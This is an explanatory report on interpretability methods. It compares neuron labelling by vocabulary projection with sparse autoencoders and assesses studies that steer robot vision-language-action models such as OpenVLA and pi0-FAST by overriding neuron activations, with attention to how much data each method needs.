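# Sparse Autoencoders and Neuron-Level Interpretation: Training-Data Cost and Steering

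## What neurons, features and steering are

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior by altering its activations, the internal values it computes as it runs, without changing its weights, the values set by training. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs. It depends mainly on knowing which internal quantity represents which concept. Researchers can look for these quantities among the network's own neurons, or they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that reconstructs the first network's activations from a large learned dictionary of candidate concepts.

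Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, chose neurons over SAEs for models that control robots. They conceded that an SAE can better separate concepts spread over many neurons, but their method needs no additional training data. This matters in robotics, where data is expensive to collect and open datasets are small compared with those for text. They were also concerned that an SAE's results vary with its training dataset, since an open robot dataset probably won't cover every concept that a robot model has kept from its earlier training on web images and text.

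To judge that trade-off, a reader has to know how a concept can be spread over neurons and what counts as data.

### The running vector and the neurons

The models in this report are transformers, as are almost all current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of typically a few thousand numbers for each token position. The vector starts as an entry from a lookup table, and each layer in turn reads it and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

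Each layer adds to the vector twice. Its attention block brings in information from other token positions, and its feed-forward block then works on each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of actionable interpretability methods, gives the first sum as *x* + attention(*x*), leaving out a rescaling operation. The feed-forward block takes that sum as its input and adds its own output to it. Because each block only adds to the vector, the vector at the end of the model equals its starting value plus every block's contribution, and one can ask what difference any single contribution made.

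The neurons sit in the feed-forward block. The block first multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix, then applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number. Each output is one neuron's activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to this token in this context. Many recent models compute the activation as a product of two such numbers, one acting as a gate on the other, but there is still one activation per neuron. Each neuron then multiplies its own vector, called its value vector, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The value vector is the same for every input, so only the activation changes from token to token.

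After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix that holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, which is higher the further the vector points along that token's direction. The model then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. So if a layer adds a vector that points along the direction for "quick", it raises the score of "quick", unless a later layer cancels the effect.

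### Concepts as directions

A list of numbers is also an arrow in a space with one dimension for each entry. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks often represent a concept as a direction in that space. Häon and colleagues give the example that someone who has found the direction for "fast" can see when the model uses the concept and how it affects the output. In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues measure how strongly a concept is present at a given layer and token with a single number, the dot product of the residual stream and a vector *v* of length 1 along the concept's direction. A direction that represents one concept or pattern is called a feature.

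Many features don't have a neuron to themselves. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite a neuron that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

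*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows this happening in a network small enough to draw. The researchers trained it to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, meaning present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important and gave them directions at right angles. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely present, it could keep all five, with their directions spread out like the points of a pentagon.

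Representing features this way causes interference between them. Neighbouring points of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, along its neighbour's direction. A threshold can filter that out. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present at once, the false reading rises to 0.62 and is much harder to distinguish from a real one. Sparsity matters so much because most of the possible collisions never happen when few features are present at a time. Real models also have thousands of dimensions, so feature directions can be almost perpendicular, which makes the interference between any two of them far smaller. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, likens such a network to a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron would represent a single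 concept.

Now suppose that one axis of the pentagon's plane is a neuron, and that the first feature points straight along it. The neuron responds fully to that feature and, at 0.31, to each of the two features on either side. It therefore responds to three concepts, even though nothing has gone wrong in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that feature directions are learned in training and need not match the coordinate axes, which the architecture fixes. It also suggests that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

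Researchers disagree about how often neurons and features line up. Häon and colleagues hold that for many large models meaningful directions align with individual neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* also reports such neurons but describes them as rare in large language models. Part of the disagreement may come from whether a neuron is judged by what activates it or by what it outputs. The neuron that responds to Korean text and HTTP requests is polysemantic in what activates it. Häon and colleagues label a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream, and it adds the same vector whichever trigger was present. Setting the activation by hand bypasses the triggers altogether. Even then, the neuron may not represent a single feature, since its value vector may itself be a blend of several.

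An SAE is meant to recover the overlapping directions. It represents each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary that has many more entries than the vector has dimensions.

### Steering

Zhang and colleagues describe an example of steering in a multilingual language model. Tang and colleagues looked for neurons that activate selectively for one language, then set the activations of the "Chinese-specific" neurons to zero. The model answered in English even when the prompt might have suggested Chinese. This required no retraining, and the model returns to its original behavior once the intervention stops, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights permanently.

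The example overwrites the activations of existing units. Multiplying them by a factor instead can strengthen or weaken a concept without switching it fully on or off. The other common form of steering leaves the units alone and adds a vector to the residual stream, replacing *x* with *x* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction of the concept and α sets the strength. A neuron contributes to the stream only through its value vector, so raising its activation by α has the same effect as adding α times that vector to the stream.

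Zhang and colleagues note that people usually have to find the right steering strength by trial and error, and that steering a polysemantic unit can cause side effects or make the model worse in general. Superposition contributes to these side effects because pushing along a direction that three concepts share changes all three, when the person steering may have meant to change only one.

### Robot models and action tokens

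A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" and outputs robot movements. It is usually made by taking a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about pictures, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), RT-2 introduced this type of model by having a vision-language model output robot actions as discrete tokens.

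A language model can only emit tokens from its vocabulary, so the designers of such a VLA have to make room there for tokens that represent movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers divided each dimension of the robot's action into 256 equal bins. The bins cover the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, so that a few extreme movements don't make all of them coarser. Naming the bins took 256 tokens, but the tokenizer of Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, had only 100 spare ones, so the developers overwrote the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary with action tokens. According to *SCALE* (2026), the model emits seven of these at each control step: three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

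Another VLA, π0-FAST, uses its 2,048 action tokens differently. Its tokenizer, FAST, converts movement over time into frequencies and then compresses the result, according to *SA-VLA* (2026). A single token therefore has no simple meaning such as "a little to the left". In both models, though, words and movements share one vocabulary and one output matrix. A neuron can raise the scores of the word "slow" and some action token at the same time, which makes it possible to look for English concepts inside a model that outputs only movement.

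Some VLAs work differently. Grant and colleagues describe OpenVLA-OFT, which replaced the discrete tokens with continuous numbers, and π0.5, which generates movements with a separate module called an action expert. Some authors also use "action token" much more loosely. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) counts eight types, including plans in ordinary language and snippets of code. Here the term means only a vocabulary entry that the robot's software decodes into movement.

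### Four things called data

When people say that a method needs a lot of data, or none, they may have any of these in mind:

1. Inputs, meaning text, or images with instructions, that someone runs through the model. They need no labels.
2. Activations that someone records during those runs. At any one layer each token position yields one vector, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 of them.
3. Labelled examples of a concept. These might be a set of prompts that call up happiness and a neutral set to compare them with, or pairs of robot scenes that differ only in whether the gripper should open or close.
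4. Robot demonstrations, recordings of a robot carrying out a task under expert control, complete with the actions it took. VLAs learn from these.

An SAE needs the first two. It is trained to rebuild the activations, which doesn't require labels for the concepts they contain. Labelled examples are usually used later, to find which of the SAE's many entries corresponds to happiness. Zhang and colleagues describe doing this by comparing each entry's average activation on a positive and a negative set. Labelling neurons from the weights requires none of the four, although a person or a program still has to read the resulting lists of tokens and decide what the tokens in each list have in common.

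The shortage in robotics is mostly of the fourth kind. *OpenVLA* put even the largest robot manipulation datasets at between 100,000 and 1 million examples. That limits VLA training, but the same limit doesn't apply directly to SAEs. Khan and colleagues steered a simulated robot's gripper with an SAE that others had already trained on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the ordinary language model that served as the VLA's text decoder. They needed labelled pairs of scenes to find the direction, but no demonstrations. Grant and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations recorded while robot policies ran, so the inputs came from the policies' own attempts at the tasks.

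Häon and colleagues collected demonstrations because π0-FAST could not reasonably perform tasks on their robot arm without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on 75 episodes of one task and 120 of another, deliberately varying the height or speed of the movements to create behaviours to steer towards. Their claim to need no additional training data applies to finding the neurons and choosing the intervention, not to getting the robot to do the tasks, which took the most expensive kind of data.

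## Reading a neuron from the tokens it promotes

A neuron's value vector is fixed, so anyone with the model's weights can work out which tokens the neuron promotes. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used these tokens to label neurons in language models. Häon and colleagues later applied the method to robot models.

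### The procedure

The output of a feed-forward block is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) w_i

Here x is the vector that the block reads, f_i(x) is the activation of neuron i, and w_i is that neuron's value vector. Labelling neuron i takes four steps:

1. Take w_i from the weights, where it is one row of the block's second matrix.
2. Multiply it by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. This step is the vocabulary projection.
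3. Sort the tokens by score and list the highest. Geva and colleagues listed 30.
4. Label the neuron if the tokens share a pattern. Geva and colleagues required at least four of the 30 to fit it.

The second step works because the model scores its final vector with the same matrix. If e is the matrix's row for a token, the neuron changes that token's score from e·x to e·x + f_i(x)(e·w_i). The product e·w_i depends only on the weights, and the activation f_i(x) scales it equally for every token. The input therefore affects the size of these changes, but the order of the tokens on the neuron's list stays the same as long as the activation is positive.

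This method leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling operation that many models apply before the output matrix. Geva and colleagues compared the top-30 token lists for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with and without it. The overlap (tokens on both lists divided by tokens on either) averaged 64.5%, so about 23 of the 30 tokens stayed the same. For random vectors, the overlap was close to zero.

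### A worked example

The example model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of four tokens. One of its neurons has the value vector (1, 0.2). The score for "careful", for instance, is 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.6. The last two columns give each token's probability after the neuron acts, if all four tokens started at 25%.

| Token | Row of the output matrix | Score | Probability at activation 0.5 | Probability at activation −0.5 |
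|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 42% | 8% |
| careful | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.6 | 35% | 10% |
| red | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 17% | 20% |
| fast | (−2, 0) | −2.0 | 6% | 61% |

A label of "slow" or "caution", taken from the top of the list, fits this neuron when its activation is 0.5. At −0.5, every score changes sign, and the neuron makes "fast" the most likely token.

Whether a neuron can have a negative activation depends on the type of feed-forward block. Some models use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their neurons never have negative activations. GPT-2 uses GELU, which lets small negative values through, and Geva and colleagues sometimes found neurons with negative activations among the ten largest contributors to a layer's output. In a gated block, the negative values can be large. Häon and colleagues give the activation in the robot model π0 as GELU(a) × b, where the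 neuron computes a and b from the same input with separate weights. According to *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), the gate, GELU(a), is mostly positive and determines whether the neuron fires, while b determines the sign of the activation.

It therefore makes sense to read both ends of the list for gated models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to a language model, which writes the description. The activation's sign is mostly not a problem in steering, because the person who sets the activation also chooses its sign.

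### How often the lists make sense

Geva and colleagues tested their method on two language models. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, about 36,000 value vectors and a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces. The other, which they call WikiLM, has 16 layers, about 65,000 value vectors and a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer and had graduate students in language processing look for patterns among each vector's top 30 tokens. The list for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The list for another included "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein".

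People are good at finding patterns in any list of 30 words, so annotators also examined the top tokens of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In WikiLM, they connected 55.1% of the real vectors' top tokens to some concept, against 22.7% for the random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The difference was larger for patterns of meaning than for patterns of grammar. In GPT-2, annotators connected 24.9% of the real vectors' top tokens to a pattern of meaning, against 4% for the random vectors.

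These are shares of tokens, not of neurons. Annotators found an average of 1.1 concepts per real value vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, but they also found about 0.5 per random vector. So four matching tokens out of 30 are weak evidence about any particular neuron, even though real value vectors as a group clearly show more patterns than random ones. Geva and colleagues think their numbers are, if anything, too low, because the annotators saw the tokens without context, many tokens were rare words or fragments, and some patterns, such as villages in Europe near rivers, took outside knowledge to spot.

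Some evidence also suggests that the top of the list matters more than the bottom. In a larger, 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues looked at the ten neurons in each layer that contributed most to its output. When a layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, the highest score that any of the ten gave this token averaged 8.5, and the lowest averaged −4.9. When a token dropped out of first place, its highest and lowest scores averaged 4.0 and −3.6, and its mean score was close to zero. So tokens seem to lose first place mainly because neurons push other tokens past them.

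### Value vectors in robot models

A VLA such as π0 outputs only action tokens, so its training could have erased the word patterns in its neurons. Häon and colleagues checked this by comparing π0 with PaliGemma-3B, the vision-language model it is built on. They took ten random value vectors from each of the 18 layers in each model, 180 per model, and counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. They then separated semantic patterns from shallow ones, such as words that begin with the same three letters.

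One vector in layer 15 of π0 promotes "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and one in layer 18 promotes Spanish given names. The top ten tokens promoted by a vector in layer 1 are all action tokens. Häon and colleagues show the rates of meaningful vectors in a bar chart and describe them as similar in the two models, but don't give numbers in the text. They conclude that training on robot data didn't destroy the organization of concepts that π0 inherited.

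The sample is small for that conclusion. Some of the neurons steered later in the study have index numbers above 275,000, so the sample covers fewer than one value vector in 1,500. Precision depends more on the number of vectors read than on that fraction. If half of 180 vectors are meaningful, the margin of error is about plus or minus 7 percentage points, and a comparison between two such samples could easily miss a change of 10 points. For a single layer, five meaningful vectors out of ten would be consistent with a true rate from about 20% to 80%. The results can rule out a collapse of the word patterns but not a moderate loss.

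The counting rule is also lenient. One PaliGemma vector gets the label "image-sourcing websites" because its list begins with "pixabay", "gettyimages", "shutterstock" and "unsplash". The next six tokens are "uefa", "Ferdin", "plak", "makro", "Hæ" and "Lombar". Häon and colleagues took the rule from Geva and colleagues but report no comparison with random vectors, so it's hard to say how many of the vectors they counted as meaningful would have passed by chance.

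Häon and colleagues also claim that VLA training rewired less than 25% of the neurons for action prediction, but they don't explain how they got this figure. The closest measurement they describe is the share of action tokens among each vector's top 100 tokens, which can't be converted directly into a share of neurons. Action tokens are most common in the last layer, but they make up at least a few percent in every layer of both OpenVLA and π0. That is more than an even spread would give, at least in OpenVLA, where the 256 action tokens are 0.8% of a vocabulary of 32,000. Häon and colleagues infer that VLAs compute their movements from the earliest layers on, rather than processing the task first and control afterward.

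Häon and colleagues also compared models statistically, without relying on human judgement to spot patterns. They took the base π0-FAST and a version fine-tuned on DROID, a large dataset of robot manipulation, and counted how often each token appeared near the top of the value vectors' lists in each model. They then tested whether the two proportions differed. Almost all of the most significant differences involved action tokens. These were spread fairly evenly over the base model's value vectors, whereas in the fine-tuned model some appeared often and others rarely.

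Words changed much less. The 200 tokens most common in DROID's task instructions appeared on average 1.2 times as often after fine-tuning. Some became rarer, perhaps because they had been even more common in π0-FAST's original training instructions, which Häon and colleagues couldn't access to check. This is fairly encouraging for steering, since a neuron that promoted "slow" before fine-tuning probably still does. It is less clear that the neuron will still have the same effect on the robot. Häon and colleagues report that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models and tasks, so a vector aligned with "up" may behave differently in another setting.

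### What the lists leave out

The projection treats a value vector as if it went straight to the output matrix. This is nearly true for a neuron in the last layer, but many later layers read what an early-layer neuron writes to the stream and may respond to it. In the worked example, a later neuron could activate on the vector (1, 0.2) and add (−2, 0). The list would still have "slow" at the top, even though the model would be less likely to output "slow" than if the first neuron had been inactive.

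This problem is worse in some models and layers than in others. Geva and colleagues found patterns in all layers, including early ones, but a pattern in the list doesn't show that the model uses the vector that way. Avrahamy and colleagues chose the layers for their main experiments by how well each aligns with the vocabulary, and used layers 18 and 22 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They considered even layer 4 suitable in Gemma-2-2B, because Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score them at the end. When Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA with "up" neurons, those from the early half of the model moved the arm far less than those from the late half. This weakens the inference from action tokens in early layers, since those tokens may not reflect what the early neurons contribute to the movement.

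Gur-Arieh and colleagues measure a neuron's full effect on token scores by running 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, setting the neuron to a high activation, and recording which scores change most. This captures what later layers do with the neuron's vector and requires about 1,000 tokens of input.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* points out that interpretability tools for language models rely on properties such as a single residual stream and a single output matrix. It warns that VLAs, which control robots, lack between two and six of these properties, depending on their design, yet the tools still produce plausible numbers. OpenVLA and π0-FAST keep the single output matrix, but in a model that generates movements with a separate module, the projection can still find neurons for "slow" without being able to connect them to any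 movement.

Some neurons promote several concepts, but a list of 30 tokens mostly shows what the value vector promotes most strongly, and weaker concepts may never appear. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE to find these concepts from the weights alone. It is based on the observation that neurons with one clear concept tend to give extreme scores to a few tokens and middling scores to the rest, a pattern with high kurtosis. ROTATE turns a neuron's weight vector towards a nearby direction whose token scores have higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks the tokens that stand out and searches again, 50 times per vector. Each resulting direction is meant to represent one of the neuron's concepts.

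To test these directions, they removed one from a value vector and had the model put the remaining vector into words. Tokens belonging to the removed direction appeared 87% to 90% less often. Removing a different direction from the same neuron made them 14% to 24% more common on average. So at least some value vectors contain several separable concepts. A cruder approach doesn't seem to work, at least on a neuron's input weights. When Avrahamy and colleagues took the top tokens from the plain projection in Gemma, masked them and took the next ones, the resulting descriptions did no better than chance.

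ROTATE divides a neuron into concepts, but it doesn't find a concept that exists only as a combination of neurons. Geva and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their method, since value vectors might combine into new meanings and there are exponentially many possible combinations. They found that a layer's output is spread across many neurons, with the ten largest contributors typically accounting for only about 5% of it, measured by the size of each neuron's contribution. Projecting the layer's whole output doesn't solve the problem, because annotators could connect only 11.8% of its top tokens to a concept in GPT-2, against 36.7% for single value vectors, excluding stopwords and punctuation. Häon and colleagues group neurons with similar token lists, which helps when several neurons each promote "slow" but not when none of them does so alone.

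The method also requires tokens that express the concept. Häon and colleagues labelled neurons in π0 rather than OpenVLA partly because π0's larger vocabulary makes single tokens easier to interpret. But many things that matter to a robot, such as approaching a cup from its handle side, have no token in any vocabulary. A word can also be too coarse. Häon and colleagues note that a group of "slow" neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". One π0 neuron they chose for "low" has "low", "high", "low" and "high" as its first four tokens, so it might equally well represent height in general.

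Action tokens are even harder to read because OpenVLA uses the same 256 tokens for all seven numbers in an action. One OpenVLA neuron promotes "up" together with an action token that decodes to 0.428. Depending on the token's position in the sequence, 0.428 might be a change in height, a rotation or a gripper setting, so the pairing doesn't establish a direct link between the word and a particular movement.

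Finally, the list of promoted tokens describes a neuron's output but not what makes it fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on sentences about business and finance and promotes the concept of war. The feature is about trade wars and bidding wars, but someone who saw only the tokens would expect it to fire on sentences about battles.

They measured how much this matters on 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer. One language model wrote a description of each neuron, and another used it to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the neuron more on average. Descriptions based on vocabulary projection passed 71.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for those based on activating inputs. An irrelevant description should pass about half the time, so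 vocabulary projection beat chance by about 21 percentage points and activating inputs by about 36.

In a second test, the researchers amplified a neuron or other feature, let the model generate text, and asked a judge model to use the feature's description to pick that text out from texts produced by amplifying other features. Across the models and feature types studied, descriptions based on what a feature promotes usually did better than those based on its inputs, reversing the general order from the first test. The second test is more relevant to steering, while the first is more relevant to using a neuron as a detector, e.g. to notice when a robot is about to move too fast.

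### Where the saving in data comes from

The effort saved here comes from the projection, not from interpreting neurons instead of SAE latents. The more common way to label a neuron is to run a large corpus through the model, record the neuron's activation on every token, and look at the passages where it was highest. Zhang and colleagues describe ranking by activation as "training-free but data-dependent". Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that collecting the passages can take a lot of resources, and that different datasets can lead to different descriptions of the same neuron. For a VLA, the corpus would have to consist of camera images with instructions.

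Work that starts from the weights often still uses data. Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron with ROTATE without using data, but they had a language model describe the resulting directions from both their top tokens and activating examples from a corpus of 2 million tokens.

Reading the projected token lists by hand is slow. Annotators in the study by Geva and colleagues took 8.5 minutes per value vector on average, so reading every value vector in the smallest GPT-2 would take more than 5,000 hours. A language model can read the lists instead, or researchers can search them for a keyword, as Häon and colleagues did to find the neurons they steered on their robot arm.

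The projection also works on vectors that don't belong to neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied it to SAE latents by multiplying the direction that each latent writes by the output matrix. Once an SAE has been trained, labelling its latents from their tokens therefore requires no more data than labelling neurons does, but training the SAE does require data.

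## Steering a model by setting neuron activations

Once neurons have labels, someone can steer a model by setting the activations of the relevant ones. Geva and colleagues made GPT-2's generated text almost 50% less toxic by raising the weights of ten value vectors. Häon and colleagues tried the same idea on robots, where success depends on how an arm moves.

### The override

The method has three steps:

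1. Choose a group S of neurons whose top tokens share a theme, such as speed.
2. Whenever the model runs, replace the activation of every neuron in S with the same constant, α.
3. Let the rest of the model run as usual.

If a neuron's natural activation is f_i(x) and its value vector is w_i, the override changes the residual stream by

Δx = Σ (α − f_i(x)) w_i, summed over the neurons in S.

The change affects the scores of the action tokens both directly and through the later layers, which take the changed stream as input.

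Overwriting an activation, unlike adding to it, replaces the neuron's natural value, so setting a neuron to 10 weakens it if its activation would have been 12. The neuron also stops responding to context, so a "slow" neuron has the same activation whether the robot arm is crossing an empty table or about to grip something. In exploratory experiments, Häon and colleagues also tried overwriting only the gate in OpenVLA, so that the input still partly determines the activation's size and sign. This performed about as well.

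They chose some groups by hand and others by a nearest-neighbour search. For the search, they took the five tokens each value vector promotes most and averaged those tokens' rows in the output matrix, giving more weight to tokens it promotes more strongly. They then grouped vectors whose averages pointed in similar directions, using 10, 20 or 40 neighbours. To steer "up", they picked the group whose centre was closest to the row for "up".

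### Group size and strength

Suppose a group has ten neurons in one layer, with value vectors of length 1 and natural activations near zero. At α = 10, each neuron adds a vector of length 10. Together, the ten vectors shift the stream by 100 if they all point the same way, but by only 10 × √10, or about 31.6, if they are at right angles to one another.

Doubling α doubles the shift in both cases. Doubling the group to 20 neurons raises the shift to 200 if the vectors are aligned but only to 44.7 if they are at right angles. Enlarging the group at the same α therefore also strengthens the intervention, so an experiment that changes only the group size can't separate the two effects. Real value vectors also differ in length, so the same α produces a larger shift for some neurons than for others. An α of 10 might be mild in one model and destructive in another, depending on how long their residual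 stream vectors are.

### Tests on a simulated arm

Häon and colleagues first steered OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, a benchmark of ten simulated tasks with several stages each. They picked "fast" and "slow" groups of 10 or 20 neurons by hand, set α to values from 2 to 20, and ran each setting ten times per task. On average, the arm moved 27.73% further with "fast" groups than with "slow" groups, and the largest difference was 148.54%.

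This compares two steered robots, so the gap could come entirely from the "slow" neurons slowing the arm. Effect sizes (the difference in means divided by the typical spread) also varied widely, from −0.091 to 1.419. At least one comparison therefore apparently went slightly in the wrong direction.

Häon and colleagues report p < 0.001 for all ten matched comparisons. But an effect of 0.091 would normally require more than 1,000 independent pairs to reach that significance level, and each setting had only 100 rollouts. Either the paired rollouts were extremely similar, or the test used smaller units, such as time steps, which aren't independent. The average difference is more informative than the p-values.

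Häon and colleagues also tested how the neurons' location in the model affects steering, using "up" groups from the early half, the late half or all layers. The arm's average displacement along the Y axis was 0.007 for early neurons, 0.086 for late ones and 0.098 for all layers. The last two are close, probably because a search over all layers mostly finds late neurons. Nine of the ten neurons in the all-layer group they list come from the late half. Late groups could also match all-layer groups at larger group sizes and higher α.

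The results also varied a lot around these averages. The effect size between early and late groups was only 0.376, which implies a spread of about 0.2, more than twice the late groups' average displacement. So "up" neurons moved the arm in the intended direction on average, but any single run could easily go the other way.

### Tests on real robots

Häon and colleagues ran their physical tests with π0-FAST on a UR5 robot arm. For each concept, they set the activations of six neurons to α = 10 and compared the result with no steering, six random neurons at the same α, and extra words in the instruction. They ran ten rollouts per condition.

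In the height test, Häon and colleagues recorded how high the arm lifted a toy penguin while carrying it to a basket. "Low" neurons produced the lowest trajectories overall, while "high" neurons gave results similar to no steering. Similarly, in the speed test, "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements, but "fast" neurons made little difference. The researchers suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. That is possible, but a third of its training episodes showed high carries and a third showed fast ones.

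Random neurons also made little difference, which suggests that the "low" and "slow" neurons worked because of what they promote. This control is fairly weak, though, because Häon and colleagues used the same six random neurons throughout, and another six might have behaved differently.

The speed test has a bigger limitation: all the variants predicted actions from the same camera images, but the robot executed only the unsteered model's actions. The "slow" model's actions therefore never affected the images it received. If the robot had executed them, it might have carried the toy slowly to the plate or stalled before reaching it.

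Adding words to the instruction had less effect than steering in both tests. However, the resulting instructions were odd, such as "slow safe place seal on blue plate", and the model had been fine-tuned with only one or two fixed instructions per task, so it may have learned to ignore any added words.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the method on another real robot and got the opposite result. They gave π0.5 the instruction "Approach the chips" and tried to steer it towards red or yellow ones, again with six value vectors and a coefficient of 10. Over ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors, and the robot didn't consistently move towards the intended colour. Naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect.

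The two studies aren't directly comparable. In π0.5, the steered neurons can affect the arm only through what the action expert reads from the rest of the model. Jin and colleagues also tried to change the robot's target, while Häon and colleagues tried to change how it moved. Ten rollouts per condition on each robot are too few to show that steering neurons generally works better than changing the instruction.

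### What steering does to the task

Changing how a robot moves is of little use if it then fails its task. Häon and colleagues measured only movement, but Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) measured both movement and task success in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They steered OpenVLA on four suites of LIBERO tasks, trying to raise either the arm's height or its speed. The table gives the average success rate over the four suites and the number of suites in which the arm's mean height or speed rose at all.

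| α | Success, steering height | Mean height rose | Success, steering speed | Mean speed rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | – | 71.4% | – |
| 5 | 70.8% | 3 of 4 | 71.6% | 3 of 4 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 2 of 4 | 57.9% | 1 of 4 |
| 20 | 27.4% | 0 of 4 | 1.9% | 2 of 4 |

At α = 5 the robot still did its tasks, but steering barely changed its movement. The arm's mean height changed by no more than 2 cm in any suite, even at α = 10. At α = 20 the robot failed most tasks, and its arm was lower on average in every suite.

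Babu and colleagues argue that mean height is a poor measure because the arm has to go down to grip things. They also measured how far and for how long the arm stayed above a threshold height. At α = 20, this second measure rose in two suites and fell in the other two. Even the increases are hard to interpret, because the measure adds up over the whole run and a failed run may last longer.

Steering worked better on a second set of simulated tasks, from BridgeData V2. There, α = 20 raised average speed from 16.9 to 25.2 cm/s, but the success rate fell from 40% to 14.9%.

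The right amount of steering changes during a task. When Babu and colleagues steered a robot upwards as it put a mug in a microwave, it lifted the mug too high and hit the top of the microwave. Steering speed is also difficult because OpenVLA chooses each action from the current observation alone, so it can't calculate how fast the arm has been moving. A neuron might still favour larger steps, but the model can't detect when the arm is moving fast enough.

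Babu and colleagues therefore adjusted α at every time step. Their first controller compares the arm's measured height or speed with a target. It sets α between 0 and 20 based on the current error, the accumulated error and how quickly the error is changing. Their second controller uses reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from a reward, to choose a separate α for each neuron. The reward depends on task completion as well as height or speed.

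On LIBERO, the first controller averaged 71% success when steering height and 72.5% when steering speed, while the second averaged 73.9% and 76.1%. But mean height and speed stayed close to their unsteered values, so the controllers seem to have preserved task success largely by steering less. The second controller may also have beaten the unsteered model because it was trained on the tasks. Its results on BridgeData V2 are more impressive, with average speed rising to 21.4 cm/s and success to 48.9%. However, Babu and colleagues had to train it separately for each task, using many robot runs.

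### How much data the method needs

Häon and colleagues claim that choosing an intervention requires no fine-tuning data or interaction with the environment. This is true of finding the neurons, which requires only the weights and a list of keywords. Zhang and colleagues similarly classify replacing or scaling activations as a training-free method, but they assume that someone has already found the right units.

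The claim is weaker for the behaviour itself. The demonstrations that Häon and colleagues used to fine-tune π0-FAST for the UR5 included 25 penguin episodes at each of three heights and 40 seal episodes at each of three speeds. The instructions didn't mention height or speed, so for "low" neurons to lower the arm, the model had to connect the word with the movement without ever seeing them labelled together. But the model had already seen low carries of the same penguin to the same basket, so steering may have selected a movement it had learned. The test can't show whether steering could produce a movement missing from the demonstrations.

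The simulation results help a little here, because Häon and colleagues used an existing OpenVLA checkpoint rather than one they had trained on deliberately varied movements, but these results are less consistent than the others.

Choosing α takes trial runs as well. The "fast" and "slow" simulations used 100 rollouts for each combination of two concepts, two group sizes and six strengths, or 2,400 in total. A practitioner wouldn't need that many, but guessing α is risky. In tests by Babu and colleagues, α = 10 had almost no effect on the success rate when they steered height, but lowered it by 13.5 percentage points when they steered speed. Trial runs don't require labels or expert demonstrations, but on a physical robot they take time, and a bad setting can break something.

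Someone whose robot model already does its task can find candidate neurons without collecting any data, but still needs some test runs to find a steering strength that works.

### Fitting the neurons and strengths to examples

Work on language models suggests that even a modest amount of data can make neuron steering more precise. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Their "neurons" are individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, not feed-forward neurons. They chose these neurons from examples instead of token lists.

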